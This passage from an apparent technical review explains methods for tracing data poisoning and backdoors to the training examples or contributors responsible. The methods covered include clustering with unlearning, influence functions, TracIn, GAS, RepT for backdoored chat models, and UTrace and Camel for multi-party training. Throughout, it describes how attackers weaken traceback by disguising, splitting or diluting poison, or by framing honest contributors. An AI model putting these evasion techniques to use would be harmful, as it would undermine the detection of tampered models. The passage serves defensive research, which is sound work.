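Disguises and helper images weakened the attack long before they defeated the traceback. When the attacker pushed the disguise further or added more helpers, the attack's success rate fell to zero. This makes sense because the gradients reflect how the model represents an image. The poison works by making the model associate certain features with the attacker's label, and if those features become indistinguishable from those of clean images, the association no longer produces the error.

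Splitting the poison left the Trojan attack nearly intact, but the two clusters stayed within a certain distance of each other because all the poisoned images shared a trigger and a target label, which kept their gradients similar. Splitting quickly ruined Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew, which depend on placing the poison precisely.

Two other countermeasures also failed. One uses a trigger that works only on images from a particular class, so the network's neuron activations can't be used to separate poisoned images from clean ones. The gradients still separated them, and precision and recall fell by less than four percentage points. The other puts two different triggers with the same target label on a single input. The method grouped the poison from both triggers and kept precision and recall above 98.4%. Even when the attacker controlled half the training data, precision stayed above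 95% and recall above 92% in all the tests.

In their overview, Shan and colleagues say that the most effective countermeasure reduced precision and recall by less than 4%, but their own results for helper images show precision falling from 99.8% to 94.1%. The share of accused images that were clean therefore rose about thirtyfold, from 0.2% to 5.9%. Some of these clean images may be the helpers, which the attacker also planted, but any others belong to honest contributors.

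A weakened attack may also be good enough for some attackers. A trigger that gets a stranger past a face recognition system 21% of the time is still dangerous if the stranger can try again. But the tests show that such an attacker would probably be caught, unless the attacker finds a better countermeasure than the ones the method's designers thought of.

### Telling poisoning from other errors

Models make mistakes without being poisoned, and an evasion attack can cause an error by altering only the input, so the investigator needs to know whether there is any poison to find. The first round of the algorithm tests this. If unlearning one of the two clusters leaves the model at least as confident in its error, the search continues. If the loss on that error rises whichever cluster is unlearned, the investigator concludes that poisoning was not the cause and the search stops.

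The reasoning is that an ordinary error, or one caused by an evasion attack, depends on the exact shape of the decision boundary near the input. Unlearning any large part of the training data shifts that boundary and is likely to change the error. A backdoor depends on the poison, so it should persist when clean data is unlearned.

Shan and colleagues tested the method on four evasion attacks for each of their five datasets, with 100 misclassified inputs per combination, or 2,000 in total. They also tested it on ordinary errors on clean test images. The method didn't attribute any of these errors to poisoning. It also seems to have rarely missed actual poisoning in the main experiments. If the first round had often failed to clear a cluster, the method would have either stopped or marked the whole dataset as poisoned, and the average precision and recall could not have been so high.

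The test is less reliable in principle than these results suggest. A successful disguise could spread the poison over both clusters in the first round, and the method would then classify a real attack as an ordinary error. The method could also classify an honest mistake as an attack. If a careless supplier gave the same wrong label to thousands of photographs that share a watermark, the model would learn to respond to the watermark just as it learns a trigger, and the method would trace the error to those photographs. They would be the true cause, but the calculation cannot distinguish carelessness from malice. An attacker could also stage an event to incriminate an innocent contributor, as a later section discusses.

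### Later evidence

All of these experiments used classifiers, and the method has since done much worse on models that write code. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) applied it to such models in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, and it missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. They attribute this to the poisoned files not forming a separate cluster.

The unlearning step may also work less well on other attacks. *MUBox* (2025) compared methods for unlearning poison that the model's owner had already identified, and found that their effectiveness varied significantly with the type of attack and its settings. Unlearning does not have to work as well for a traceback as for a repair, because the traceback depends only on whether the loss rises or falls. But if unlearning a poisoned cluster failed to raise the loss, the method would classify the cluster as clean and never examine it again.

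*BEAGLE* (2023) takes a few inputs that carry a trigger from a successful attack, separates the trigger from the original image, and uses the results to improve programs that scan other models for backdoors. Its experiments covered ten backdoor attacks and 2,532 models. Hailemariam and Eshete's *PoisonSpot* (2025) records how each example changes the model's parameters during training and uses these records to flag examples that may belong to a clean-label backdoor. This approach requires the developer to start keeping records before anything goes wrong, whereas Shan and colleagues' method needs only the finished model and its training data.

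## Tracing poison by comparing gradients

The clustering method in the previous section finds groups of poisoned examples but doesn't measure the effect of each one. Another family of methods scores each training example by its effect on the misclassification, then ranks the examples by score. Early versions often ranked poison low because examples that the model has learned thoroughly get low scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, largely fixed this by comparing only the directions of gradients, not their lengths. In a test on about 67,000 phrases from film reviews, 50 of them poisoned, their method ranked nearly all the poison at the top.

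### Influence functions

The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a prediction is to delete the example, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. Doing this for each of 50,000 examples takes 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated the result without retraining, using a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s.

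Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training examples, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise it. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. At the new optimum $\theta_\epsilon$, the gradient must again be zero:

$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

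$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $R$. It describes how sharply the total loss rises as the parameters move away from the optimum. Its inverse makes the estimated change larger in directions where the loss on the other examples rises slowly.

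Deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. By the chain rule, the loss on the event $e$ then changes by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(e, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

In a traceback, $e$ is labeled with the model's wrong answer. A large positive value means that deleting $z$ would lower the model's confidence in that answer, so $z$ may be poisoned.

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose training fits $\theta$ to ten numbers by minimising half the squared distance to each, which makes $\hat\theta$ their mean and $H = 1$. If nine numbers are 0 and one is 10, the mean is 1. The formula predicts that deleting the 10 will change the mean by $(1 - 10)/10 = -0.9$, and the true change is −1. If five are 0 and five are 10, the mean is 5, and the formula gives −0.5 for each 10, or −2.5 in total. Deleting all five 10s actually changes the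 mean by −5. The formula approximates small changes, so adding up its estimates can badly understate the effect of deleting a large group.

In an experiment close to a traceback, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 hospital patients to predict readmission, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the data. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many other children. For one such child, picked at random, those four training examples were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Looking at the model's parameters had not revealed the cause.

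Attackers can use the same mathematics to create poison. The attack on the support vector machine in an earlier section differentiated the trained model with respect to a point's position, and Koh and Liang showed that a variant of their formula is equivalent to that attack. They retrained the last layer of an image network on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. They attacked 591 test images separately, each time changing one training photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and flipped the prediction for 335 of them.

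### Why the formula strains in deep networks

The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss. Neural networks violate each of these assumptions to some degree. Developers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero, and the loss is not convex, so the Hessian can have directions of negative curvature, in which the formula is not valid. Koh and Liang address this by adding a constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal, which acts like extra regularisation.

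The Hessian's size is also a problem, since a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by estimating the product $H^{-1}\nabla L(e)$ directly. They do this once per event, then multiply the result by each training example's gradient.

In tests on small models, the predicted changes closely matched the actual changes for logistic regression on MNIST. For a network with only 2,616 parameters that had not finished training, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. For a linear SVM, the formula considerably overestimated the changes, because the hinge loss has a corner and no curvature elsewhere. Replacing the corner with a smooth curve raised the correlation to 0.95.

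### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided the Hessian by asking what each example did during training. Suppose the program takes a step on example $z$ with step size $\eta_t$, moving the parameters by $-\eta_t \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$. To a first approximation, the loss on the event falls by

$$\eta_t\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(e, \theta_t)$$

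If the two gradients point the same way, learning $z$ also teaches the model the event's label. The score of $z$ is the sum of these amounts over every step that used it. Before the approximation, the scores of all the training examples add up to exactly the total fall in the event's loss, so the method divides credit for the prediction among them.

Replaying every step is impractical, but developers often save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. The practical version of TracIn calculates the product at each checkpoint for every training example:

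$$\text{TracIn}(z, e) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(e, \theta_t)$$

Pruthi and colleagues argue that TracIn suits data with near-copies better than influence functions do, because deleting one copy changes almost nothing. Shan and colleagues made the same point about groups of poison. TracIn gives each copy credit for the training steps it contributed.

To test TracIn, Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and another earlier method. But mislabelled images are hard to learn because they conflict with the rest of the data, whereas successful poison is often easy to learn. The test therefore favours scores that increase with gradient size.

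### The low-loss penalty

Hammoudeh and Lowd showed that influence functions and TracIn can miss poisoned training points even in a deliberately easy test. They trained a network to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and added 150 MNIST zeros labelled "airplane". Without the zeros, the model's answers on handwritten digits were close to chance. With them, it always classified a zero as an airplane, so the planted digits were clearly responsible. Yet neither method consistently ranked planted digits among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

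This happens because an example with a low loss tends to have a small gradient. With cross-entropy, an example's gradient contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the example's label. For a photograph at $p = 0.6$ the factor is 0.4, and for a planted zero at $p = 0.999$ it is 0.001, 400 times smaller. The digits were so easy to learn that their loss was generally several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs. Hammoudeh and Lowd proved that, for a model with a single output and a loss of the usual shape, a lower loss always means a smaller gradient at the output. They call this effect the low-loss penalty.

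Each poisoned example has a tiny gradient because the model has already learned the same pattern from the others. Shan and colleagues' clustering method avoids this problem by using a NULL label.

TracIn is less likely than influence functions to underrate poisoned examples with small gradients, because it includes checkpoints from early in training, before the model has learned the poison. It still favours examples with large gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes the opposite error, where a few outliers with very large gradients get too much credit.

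### Comparing directions

Hammoudeh and Lowd correct this by dividing each gradient by its length before multiplying, so the product is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Suppose a model has two parameters and the event's gradient is (1, 0).

| Training example | Gradient | Product with event | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 |
| Poisoned | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |

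The benign example's dot product with the event's gradient is 30 times the poisoned example's, even though much of the benign gradient points in other directions. Cosine similarity ranks the poisoned example first because its gradient points in exactly the same direction as the event's.

Applied to TracIn, this gives gradient aggregated similarity (GAS). Up to a constant factor, it is

$$\text{GAS}(z, e) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \frac{\nabla L(z, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(e, \theta_t)}{\lVert \nabla L(z, \theta_t) \rVert\; \lVert \nabla L(e, \theta_t) \rVert}$$

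Dividing by the length of the event's gradient doesn't affect the ranking at a single checkpoint, but over many checkpoints it stops the few with the largest event gradients from dominating the sum.

A layerwise version of the comparison normalises each layer's gradient separately. In two backdoored networks, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but made up more than half the length of the target's gradient, so a comparison without this step could easily miss evidence in the other layers.

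Because GAS ignores the length of gradients, a clean example whose gradient was always tiny gets a high score if that gradient happens to point in the right direction, even though the example may have contributed nothing to the error. GAS therefore measures similarity, and the case for using it to find causes rests on experiments.

### Finding the planted examples

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested four attacks:

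- **Speech backdoor.** A burst of white noise at the start of a recording makes a network hear a spoken digit as the next one up. About 25 training recordings carry the trigger for each digit, alongside 3,000 clean ones.
- **Image backdoor.** The trigger is one bright pixel, four brightened pixels or a faint noise pattern. The attacker plants 150 images among 10,000 from two CIFAR-10 classes.
- **Text poisoning.** The attacker plants 50 phrases so that RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, misjudges whether one particular film review is positive. The clean data has 67,349 phrases.
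- **Clean-label image poisoning.** The attacker slightly alters 50 of 25,000 images so that a pre-trained network's features for them surround those of one target image.

They measured each ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over the ranks at which poisoned examples appear. If two poisoned examples rank first and fourth, the precisions are 1 and 0.5, and the area is about 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the poisoning rate. The table averages the published results for each attack.

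| Attack | Influence functions | TracIn (checkpoints) | GAS | Layerwise GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Image backdoor | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Text poisoning | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.998 | 0.9995 |
| Clean-label images | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Deep K-NN, a defence designed for clean-label image attacks, scored only 0.09 on the last of these. The results for GAS also depended little on the amount of poison. Its score stayed above 0.99 on film reviews with 10 to 50 planted phrases, and ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 on clean-label images with 40 to 400 poisoned images.

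According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, using only selected checkpoints may make TracIn less accurate. For finding poison, however, the checkpoint version did better than one that credits each example only for the batches it appeared in. In the frog and airplane experiment, the planted digits' typical loss varied by seven orders of magnitude within one epoch, so the batch-based score depended heavily on when each digit appeared. Scoring every example at the same checkpoints removes the effect of that timing.

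### Finding the target without a reported error

The traces so far start from an error that someone has noticed. Hammoudeh and Lowd also looked for the attack's target among many inputs when nobody had reported a mistake. Their reasoning is that a small amount of poison must be unusually influential to change a prediction, whereas an ordinary prediction rests on many weak influences. The search has four steps:

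1. Choose a set of inputs to check, and take the model's own prediction as the label of each.
2. For each input, calculate the GAS score of every training example.
3. Convert each score to an anomaly score, by subtracting the median and dividing by a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort.
4. Rank the inputs by their tenth-highest anomaly score, or by another position chosen in advance.

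Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and the scores for one input have a median of 0.02 and a spread of 0.05. If the scores follow a bell curve, the tenth-highest score will be near 0.14, which gives an anomaly score of about 2.3. If poison pushes the tenth-highest score to 0.52, the anomaly score is 10. Using the tenth-highest score instead of the highest prevents one odd training example from causing a false alarm, but it makes an attack with fewer than ten planted examples hard to detect.

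In finding targets, GAS had an area under the curve of 0.98 for both the speech backdoor and text poisoning, and 0.95 for the image backdoor. It scored 0.83 on clean-label images, where it had to find one target among 451 inputs. With a single target, this measure is 1 divided by the target's rank, so an average of 0.83 could mean that the target ranked first in about two thirds of trials and second in the rest. Layerwise GAS did slightly better on the image backdoor but scored only 0.48 on clean-label images.

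Simpler searches based on the model's confidence or on an input's distance from the training data sometimes worked well for one attack and failed on the others. For example, inputs with the one-pixel trigger were so far from the training data that a search by distance alone found nearly all of them.

The search ranks inputs, so one comes first even if the model is clean, and an analyst still has to judge whether that input is a target. The method also relies on poison being rare. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that if an attacker controls 10% of the data, the planted examples may be too common to stand out. Shan and colleagues tested their clustering method on attacks of that size, but that method needs a known error to start from.

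### Removing what the scores find

Once the search has a target, the investigator can delete the examples with the highest anomaly scores, retrain the model and repeat until the prediction for the target changes. Retraining also tests whether the deleted examples caused the error. For text poisoning, this procedure removed 99.6% of the planted phrases (about 50) and 0.02% of the clean ones (about 13), a precision of roughly 80%. For clean-label image poisoning, it removed only 65% of the poison because it stops as soon as the target's prediction changes.

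An attacker can exploit this procedure to make its user delete clean training data. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments, a model learned from planted images to associate a trigger with the label "dog", and the attacker then put the trigger on a real dog. The model's answer was correct, but the planted images influenced it so strongly that the search could mistake the dog for a target. The clean-up then deleted training data until the model got the dog wrong. It removed between 28% and 51% of the clean images, and accuracy fell by as much as 21 percentage points. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that such a false alarm occurs 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the trigger. The user would prevent this by having a person confirm that the model's answer is wrong before deleting anything.

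### An attacker who knows the method

Hammoudeh and Lowd gave the attacker two ways to hide poison from GAS. For the image backdoor, the attacker trained a similar model, scored 2,000 candidate images on it and planted the 150 with the lowest influence. This lowered GAS's area under the curve from 0.997 to 0.925.

For clean-label images, the attacker adjusted the pixels both to make the attack work and to lower the GAS scores. This reduced the area for finding the poison from 0.73 to 0.68, and the area for finding the target from 0.86 to 0.78. When the attacker gave ten times as much weight to lowering the scores, the attack's success rate fell from 63.1% to 4.8%.

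These results are encouraging, but they come from tests against an attacker with limited memory. Optimising against GAS takes at least 12 times as much memory as the ordinary attack, so on the graphics processors available, the attacker could plant only 40 images and use only four checkpoints to estimate the scores. Even before the attacker tried to hide the poison, those limits cut the attack's success rate from 77.9% to 64.3%. They also made the poison harder to find, lowering GAS's score from 0.90 to 0.73. That drop is more than three times the one caused by trying to hide the poison, which suggests that weak poison is harder to trace, as it was for the clustering method. An attacker with modern hardware could estimate the scores more accurately, but the tests did not measure how much that would help.

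### What a trace costs

GAS computes the gradient of every training example at each checkpoint. The clean-label experiment trained for 30 epochs and saved five checkpoints per epoch, so one trace computed 150 gradients per image, five times as many as training did.

On one Nvidia Tesla K80, a graphics processor that was already old in 2022, a trace took 43 minutes for the speech backdoor, 2.6 hours for the image backdoor, 6.7 hours for clean-label images and 7.7 hours for film reviews. Influence functions took between 1.3 and 5.9 hours. Checking many inputs at once takes much less time per input, because they can share the training gradients. In the clean-label test, this cut the time to 35 minutes per input. Searching all 451 inputs would still take about 11 days on one processor, though the work is easy to divide among many machines. For the film reviews, Hammoudeh and Lowd first ranked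 the inputs using very few checkpoints, then ran the full calculation only on the most suspicious ones.

### Planted examples in large language models

Gradient scores have done much worse on recent language models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with a small set of planted ones. Some planted sets taught the model to give harmful answers, and others installed a backdoor that worked on at least 99% of test prompts. They then ranked the training examples for each bad answer. The table shows how the area under the curve, calculated over the top of each ranking, ranged across the three models.

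| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.09–0.22 | 0.04–0.06 |
| TracIn | 0.12–0.26 | 0.05–0.07 |
| LESS | 0.59–0.73 | 0.05–0.11 |
| RepT | 0.997–1.00 | 1.00 |

LESS, like GAS, compares the directions of gradients. It did far better than the older methods on harmful examples but only slightly better on backdoors, where ignoring the length of the gradients is evidently not enough.

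Li and colleagues propose RepT, which compares what happens inside the model instead of changes to its parameters. RepT picks one layer and takes the list of numbers that represents the prompt just before the answer begins. It combines this list with the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's representation at the first token of the answer. This gradient shows how that representation would have to change to make the answer more likely. The score is the cosine between the combined lists for the training example and the event.

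This greatly reduces the storage the search needs. The full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes per example at two bytes per number. For Llama 2, one of the models tested, the combined list has 8,192 numbers and takes about 16 kilobytes. Li and colleagues fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters, so the gradient methods in their comparison stored much less than 14 gigabytes per example, but still far more than the combined list.

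They blame the gradient methods' failure on noise, since each example's effect is spread over a huge number of parameters. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because LESS found many of the harmful examples in the same models. RepT's perfect scores may not reflect influence either. If every planted prompt contains the same trigger, the model will tend to represent those prompts similarly, so a search for prompts that resemble the event's might find them for that reason alone. *Under the Influence* (2026) raises a similar concern about tests on pretraining data, where a high score may come from some other feature that an example shares with the event.

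Results were weaker in a harder test. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports on a search for backdoor examples among the fine-tuning data of a language model that answers questions and explains its answers. Comparing gradients of the loss on the whole response scored 0.095, slightly below the 0.105 of a random ranking. Measuring only the model's preference for its chosen answer over the alternatives raised the score to 0.30. Most of a long response may have nothing to do with the backdoor, so the investigator has to define the error narrowly. A method that compared internal representations averaged 0.26, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across three training runs.

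A high score also doesn't guarantee that deleting the example would help. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies of language models found only a weak link between estimated influence and what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. Different methods can disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. That choice matters more when the scores are added up for each contributor, as the next section covers, because the result then points to a person or company.

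All these language-model experiments with planted examples used fine-tuning data, which is small enough to score in full. But developers typically train on most pretraining text only about once, so calculating a gradient for every document at a single checkpoint would take roughly as much computation as training the model did. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) proposes training one copy of the model towards the suspicious output and another away from it, then ranking training examples by how much their loss differs between the two. This requires only each example's loss, not its gradient, but the investigator still has to run both copies over all the text.

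## Tracing poison to the party that contributed it

When several organisations supply the training data, an investigator may care more about who sent the poison than about which examples are poisoned, and may not be allowed to see the data. Some methods therefore score each contributor instead of each example. They reliably identify the source of a simple backdoor, but they often miss those responsible for subtler attacks shared among several contributors, and they can make honest contributors with unusual data look guilty.

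Organisations have two main ways to train a model together without pooling readable data. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several computers calculate with numbers that none of them can read. Each data owner splits every number into random-looking shares and sends one share to each computer. To share a 7 between two computers that work modulo 100, an owner might send 62 to one and 45 to the other, because 62 + 45 = 107, which is 7 modulo 100. Each computer can add its own shares of two secret numbers to get a share of their sum, while multiplication takes a few extra messages. The shares hide poisoned training points as well as private data.

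In federated learning, the data stays with the participants, called clients. A server sends them the current model, and each client trains it on its own data and returns only the resulting change to the parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates, often by averaging them, and starts another round. A malicious client can train on poisoned data or send an update of its own design.

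### Removing one owner at a time

*Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* (Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues, 2022) proposes audits that trace a model's errors to the responsible party under secure multi-party computation (MPC). Its method, Camel, makes one copy of the model per data owner before any audit, and each copy approximately unlearns that owner's data. After an error, the investigator runs the misclassified input through all the copies. If the loss on the wrong label is much higher in the copy that has unlearned a particular owner's data, that owner is the main suspect.

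Shan and colleagues' clustering method uses a similar test, but it can gather all the poison into one group before unlearning it. Camel has to keep the data grouped by owner. If two owners hold the same poison, a model retrained without one of them still learns the backdoor from the other, so both look innocent.

Rose and colleagues, who developed UTrace as an alternative to Camel, turned this into a theorem. Let $L_c(\theta)$ and $L_p(\theta)$ be the average losses of a model with parameters $\theta$ on clean and poisoned data. Let $\Theta_c$ and $\Theta_p$ be the sets of parameters that minimise each loss. If the two sets overlap, then for any clean share $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1,

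$$\arg\min_\theta\,\bigl[\alpha L_c(\theta) + (1-\alpha)L_p(\theta)\bigr] = \Theta_c \cap \Theta_p$$

A model in both sets has the lowest possible value of each term, so no model can have a lower total. A model outside either set has a higher value on at least one term and at best the minimum on the other, so its total is higher.

The clean share doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If two of ten owners with equal amounts of data hold identical poison, removing one owner's data raises the clean share from 8/10 to 8/9 but leaves the set of best models unchanged. Shan and colleagues' proof is uninformative here because the removal leaves the loss the same.

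The theorem requires a model flexible enough to fit the clean and poisoned data together as well as it fits each alone. This is plausible for a backdoor, because the trigger never occurs in clean images, so the model can treat images with the trigger as a separate case. Applying the theorem to owners also requires assuming that each owner holds one of only two datasets and that training finds an exact minimum. Even under these assumptions, the theorem doesn't determine which of the best models training will find, so a retrained model could still respond differently to the misclassified input.

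### Why approximate unlearning partly escapes

More exact unlearning would make this problem worse. Approximate unlearning, which Shan and colleagues also used, trains the model to be unsure about an owner's examples. This weakens a backdoor even if other owners hold the same poison.

Suppose the trigger never appears in clean data, and the model gives the attacker's label a probability of $q$ when it sees the trigger. If an owner holds a fraction $r$ of the poison and there are $K$ classes, unlearning that owner ideally changes the probability to

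$$q + r\left(\frac{1}{K} - q\right)$$

Unlearning an honest owner's data leaves it at $q$. The table gives results for ten classes when the malicious owners hold equal shares of the poison, with the loss on the attacker's label in brackets.

| Malicious owners | Consistent labels ($q$ = 100%) | Noisy labels ($q$ = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100% (0) | 20% (1.61) |
| 1 | 10% (2.30) | 10% (2.30) |
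| 2 | 55% (0.60) | 15% (1.90) |
| 4 | 77.5% (0.25) | 17.5% (1.74) |

With consistent labels, the loss starts near zero, so unlearning even a quarter of the poison raises it noticeably. An attacker can prevent this rise by giving many of the stamped images random labels. The trigger still works if the attacker's label remains the most likely one, but unlearning the data from one of four malicious owners changes the loss very little.

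Rose and colleagues tested such an attack, along with a "permutation" backdoor that moves every class to a different one. For example, the trigger might make the model classify dogs as frogs and frogs as trucks. The model must recognise a dog to label it "frog", so unlearning an honest owner's dog examples can also disrupt the error and make that owner look guilty. When one malicious owner in ten combined this backdoor with noisy labels, the average of 1 divided by that owner's rank was 0.32, compared with 0.29 for a random ranking.

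### Scoring an owner by its most suspicious examples

At each saved checkpoint, UTrace compares the direction of every training example's gradient with that of the misclassified input, using the cosine scores from the previous section. It does this without removing any owner's data. An example's score at a given checkpoint doesn't depend on how many copies of it other owners hold.

The method then has to combine thousands of scores into one for each owner. Averaging them all would hide a small amount of poison. Suppose an owner has 5,000 examples, of which 0.1%, or five, are poison with a score of 0.9. The clean scores average 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The five poisoned examples raise the owner's average by

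$$0.001 \times (0.9 - 0.05) = 0.00085$$

Honest owners' averages vary by about $0.1/\sqrt{5000} = 0.0014$ by chance, which is enough to hide the poison's effect. UTrace instead averages only each owner's $k$ highest scores. With $k = 32$ and clean scores that follow a bell curve, an honest owner scores about 0.33 and the malicious one about 0.42. This difference is more than ten times the typical variation between honest owners.

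Rose and colleagues used $k = 32$ for images and text. Values below 16 weakened the method on CIFAR-10, and values of 64 or more made it much worse at tracing BadNet, the backdoor that stamps and relabels images. They explain that a large $k$ lets clean examples dominate an owner's score. That can't be the whole reason, because even when four owners shared the 2,500 stamped images, each had about 625, far more than 64.

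Storing the gradients is a separate problem. ResNet-18, the network used for CIFAR-10, has about 11 million parameters. Keeping full gradients for 50,000 images at 50 checkpoints would take around 110 terabytes at four bytes per number. UTrace keeps only the gradient $g$ of the last layer and multiplies it by a random table $G$, which compresses it to 64 numbers. The entries of $G$ come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/64, which preserves dot products on average:

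$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Gu)\cdot(Gv)\bigr] = u \cdot v$$

This reduces the storage to about 0.64 gigabytes. For two unrelated gradients of length one, the error in the dot product at one checkpoint is typically about $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. UTrace draws a new table at each checkpoint so that one unlucky draw can't distort the whole score.

The investigator can use the scores to rank the owners, or accuse every owner whose score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, Rose and colleagues traced ordinary errors in clean models and chose a value that would falsely accuse about 0.1% of honest owners.

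### Results with one to four malicious owners

They tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, the EMBER malware dataset and film reviews. In the main tests, ten owners held nearly the same mix of classes, and between one and four of them shared the poison. The table shows the percentage of malicious owners that each method flagged on CIFAR-10. The subpopulation attack mislabels a cluster of similar images, and Sleeper Agent is a clean-label backdoor based on Witches' Brew.

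| Attack | UTrace, one malicious | UTrace, four malicious | Unlearning, one malicious | Unlearning, four malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.8 | 95.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Subpopulation | 72.2 | 24.0 | 92.1 | 1.6 |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| Sleeper Agent | 35.3 | 0.2 | 79.4 | 9.4 |
| BadNet, noisy labels | 99.5 | 95.3 | 22.1 | 0 |
| BadNet, permutation | 100 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 18.7 |
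| BadNet, both changes | 99.8 | 90.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Unlearning identified every owner behind the ordinary BadNet attack, but its threshold was poorly calibrated. With one malicious owner, it wrongly flagged 2.5% of the honest owners, or about one honest owner every four or five traces. UTrace wrongly flagged 0.02%, or about one every 500 traces.

UTrace often ranked the owners in nearly the right order even when it flagged none of them. With four malicious owners in the Witches' Brew attack, one of them always ranked first, yet none crossed the threshold. This is probably because the scores measure how much an owner stands out from the others, and each of four malicious owners in a group of ten stands out less than a single one would. An investigator who can follow up on a ranking by other means would get much more from UTrace than one who relies on the threshold.

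The distinction between ranking owners and setting a threshold also weakens the case against unlearning. On film reviews, unlearning ranked the owners perfectly for all four attacks, however many owners were malicious. With four malicious owners, though, its threshold caught at most 5% of them, while UTrace's caught between 34% and 85%. UTrace's advantage on this dataset comes entirely from its more usable threshold.

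With 20 data owners, eight of them malicious, UTrace identified 60% of the owners behind the subpopulation attack, while unlearning identified none. For BadNet, UTrace identified 43% and unlearning identified all of them. On EMBER, UTrace identified at least 98% of the owners behind a backdoor when the trigger used features the detector relied on, but no more than 33% when the trigger used randomly chosen features.

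In the CIFAR-10 tests, between 2.5% and 50% of each malicious owner's data was poison, far more than the 0.1% in the dilution example. The attacks with noisy labels and permutations were designed to defeat unlearning, and Rose and colleagues did not test any designed to defeat UTrace. They suggest that poison might act through the network's earlier layers without its gradients resembling that of the misclassified input.

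### What an audit costs under MPC

Calculations that are trivial on readable data become slow under MPC. For the malware and image tests, UTrace therefore uses ordinary dot products to shortlist each owner's examples, avoiding the slow division and square root in the cosine. On film reviews, the shortlist missed the relevant poison, so Rose and colleagues calculated every cosine. The low-loss penalty from the previous section may explain the miss, since an ordinary dot product ranks well-learned poison too low.

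On CIFAR-10, preparing for audits with UTrace added an estimated 1,372 hours (57 days) to training under a protocol that tolerates cheating by the computers. Camel's preparation took 2,734 hours. If the computers could be trusted to follow the protocol, the figures fell to 374 hours for UTrace and 696 for Camel. Camel was faster after an error, because each copy of the model only has to classify the input. Under the stricter protocol, it took 27 seconds on a local network, while UTrace took three to four minutes. Over a simulated long-distance connection, Camel took 73 minutes and UTrace took about six hours.

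UTrace stores compressed gradients during training, so owners don't have to supply their data again for an audit. If they did, a malicious owner could replace the poison with clean data. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) addresses that problem with cryptographic commitments, which let an auditor check that data has not changed.

### Honest clients who look guilty

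The owners in the UTrace tests had similar data, but clients in federated learning often don't. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify a particular truck as a bird. An honest client with many bird photos will send updates that make the model more likely to classify almost anything as a bird, including the truck.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, designed a method called FLForensics to tell such clients from malicious ones. During training, the server saves the model and every participating client's update at intervals, by default every tenth round. After an error on input $x$ with wrong label $y$, it gives client $i$ the score

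$$s_i = -\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot g_t^{(i)}$$

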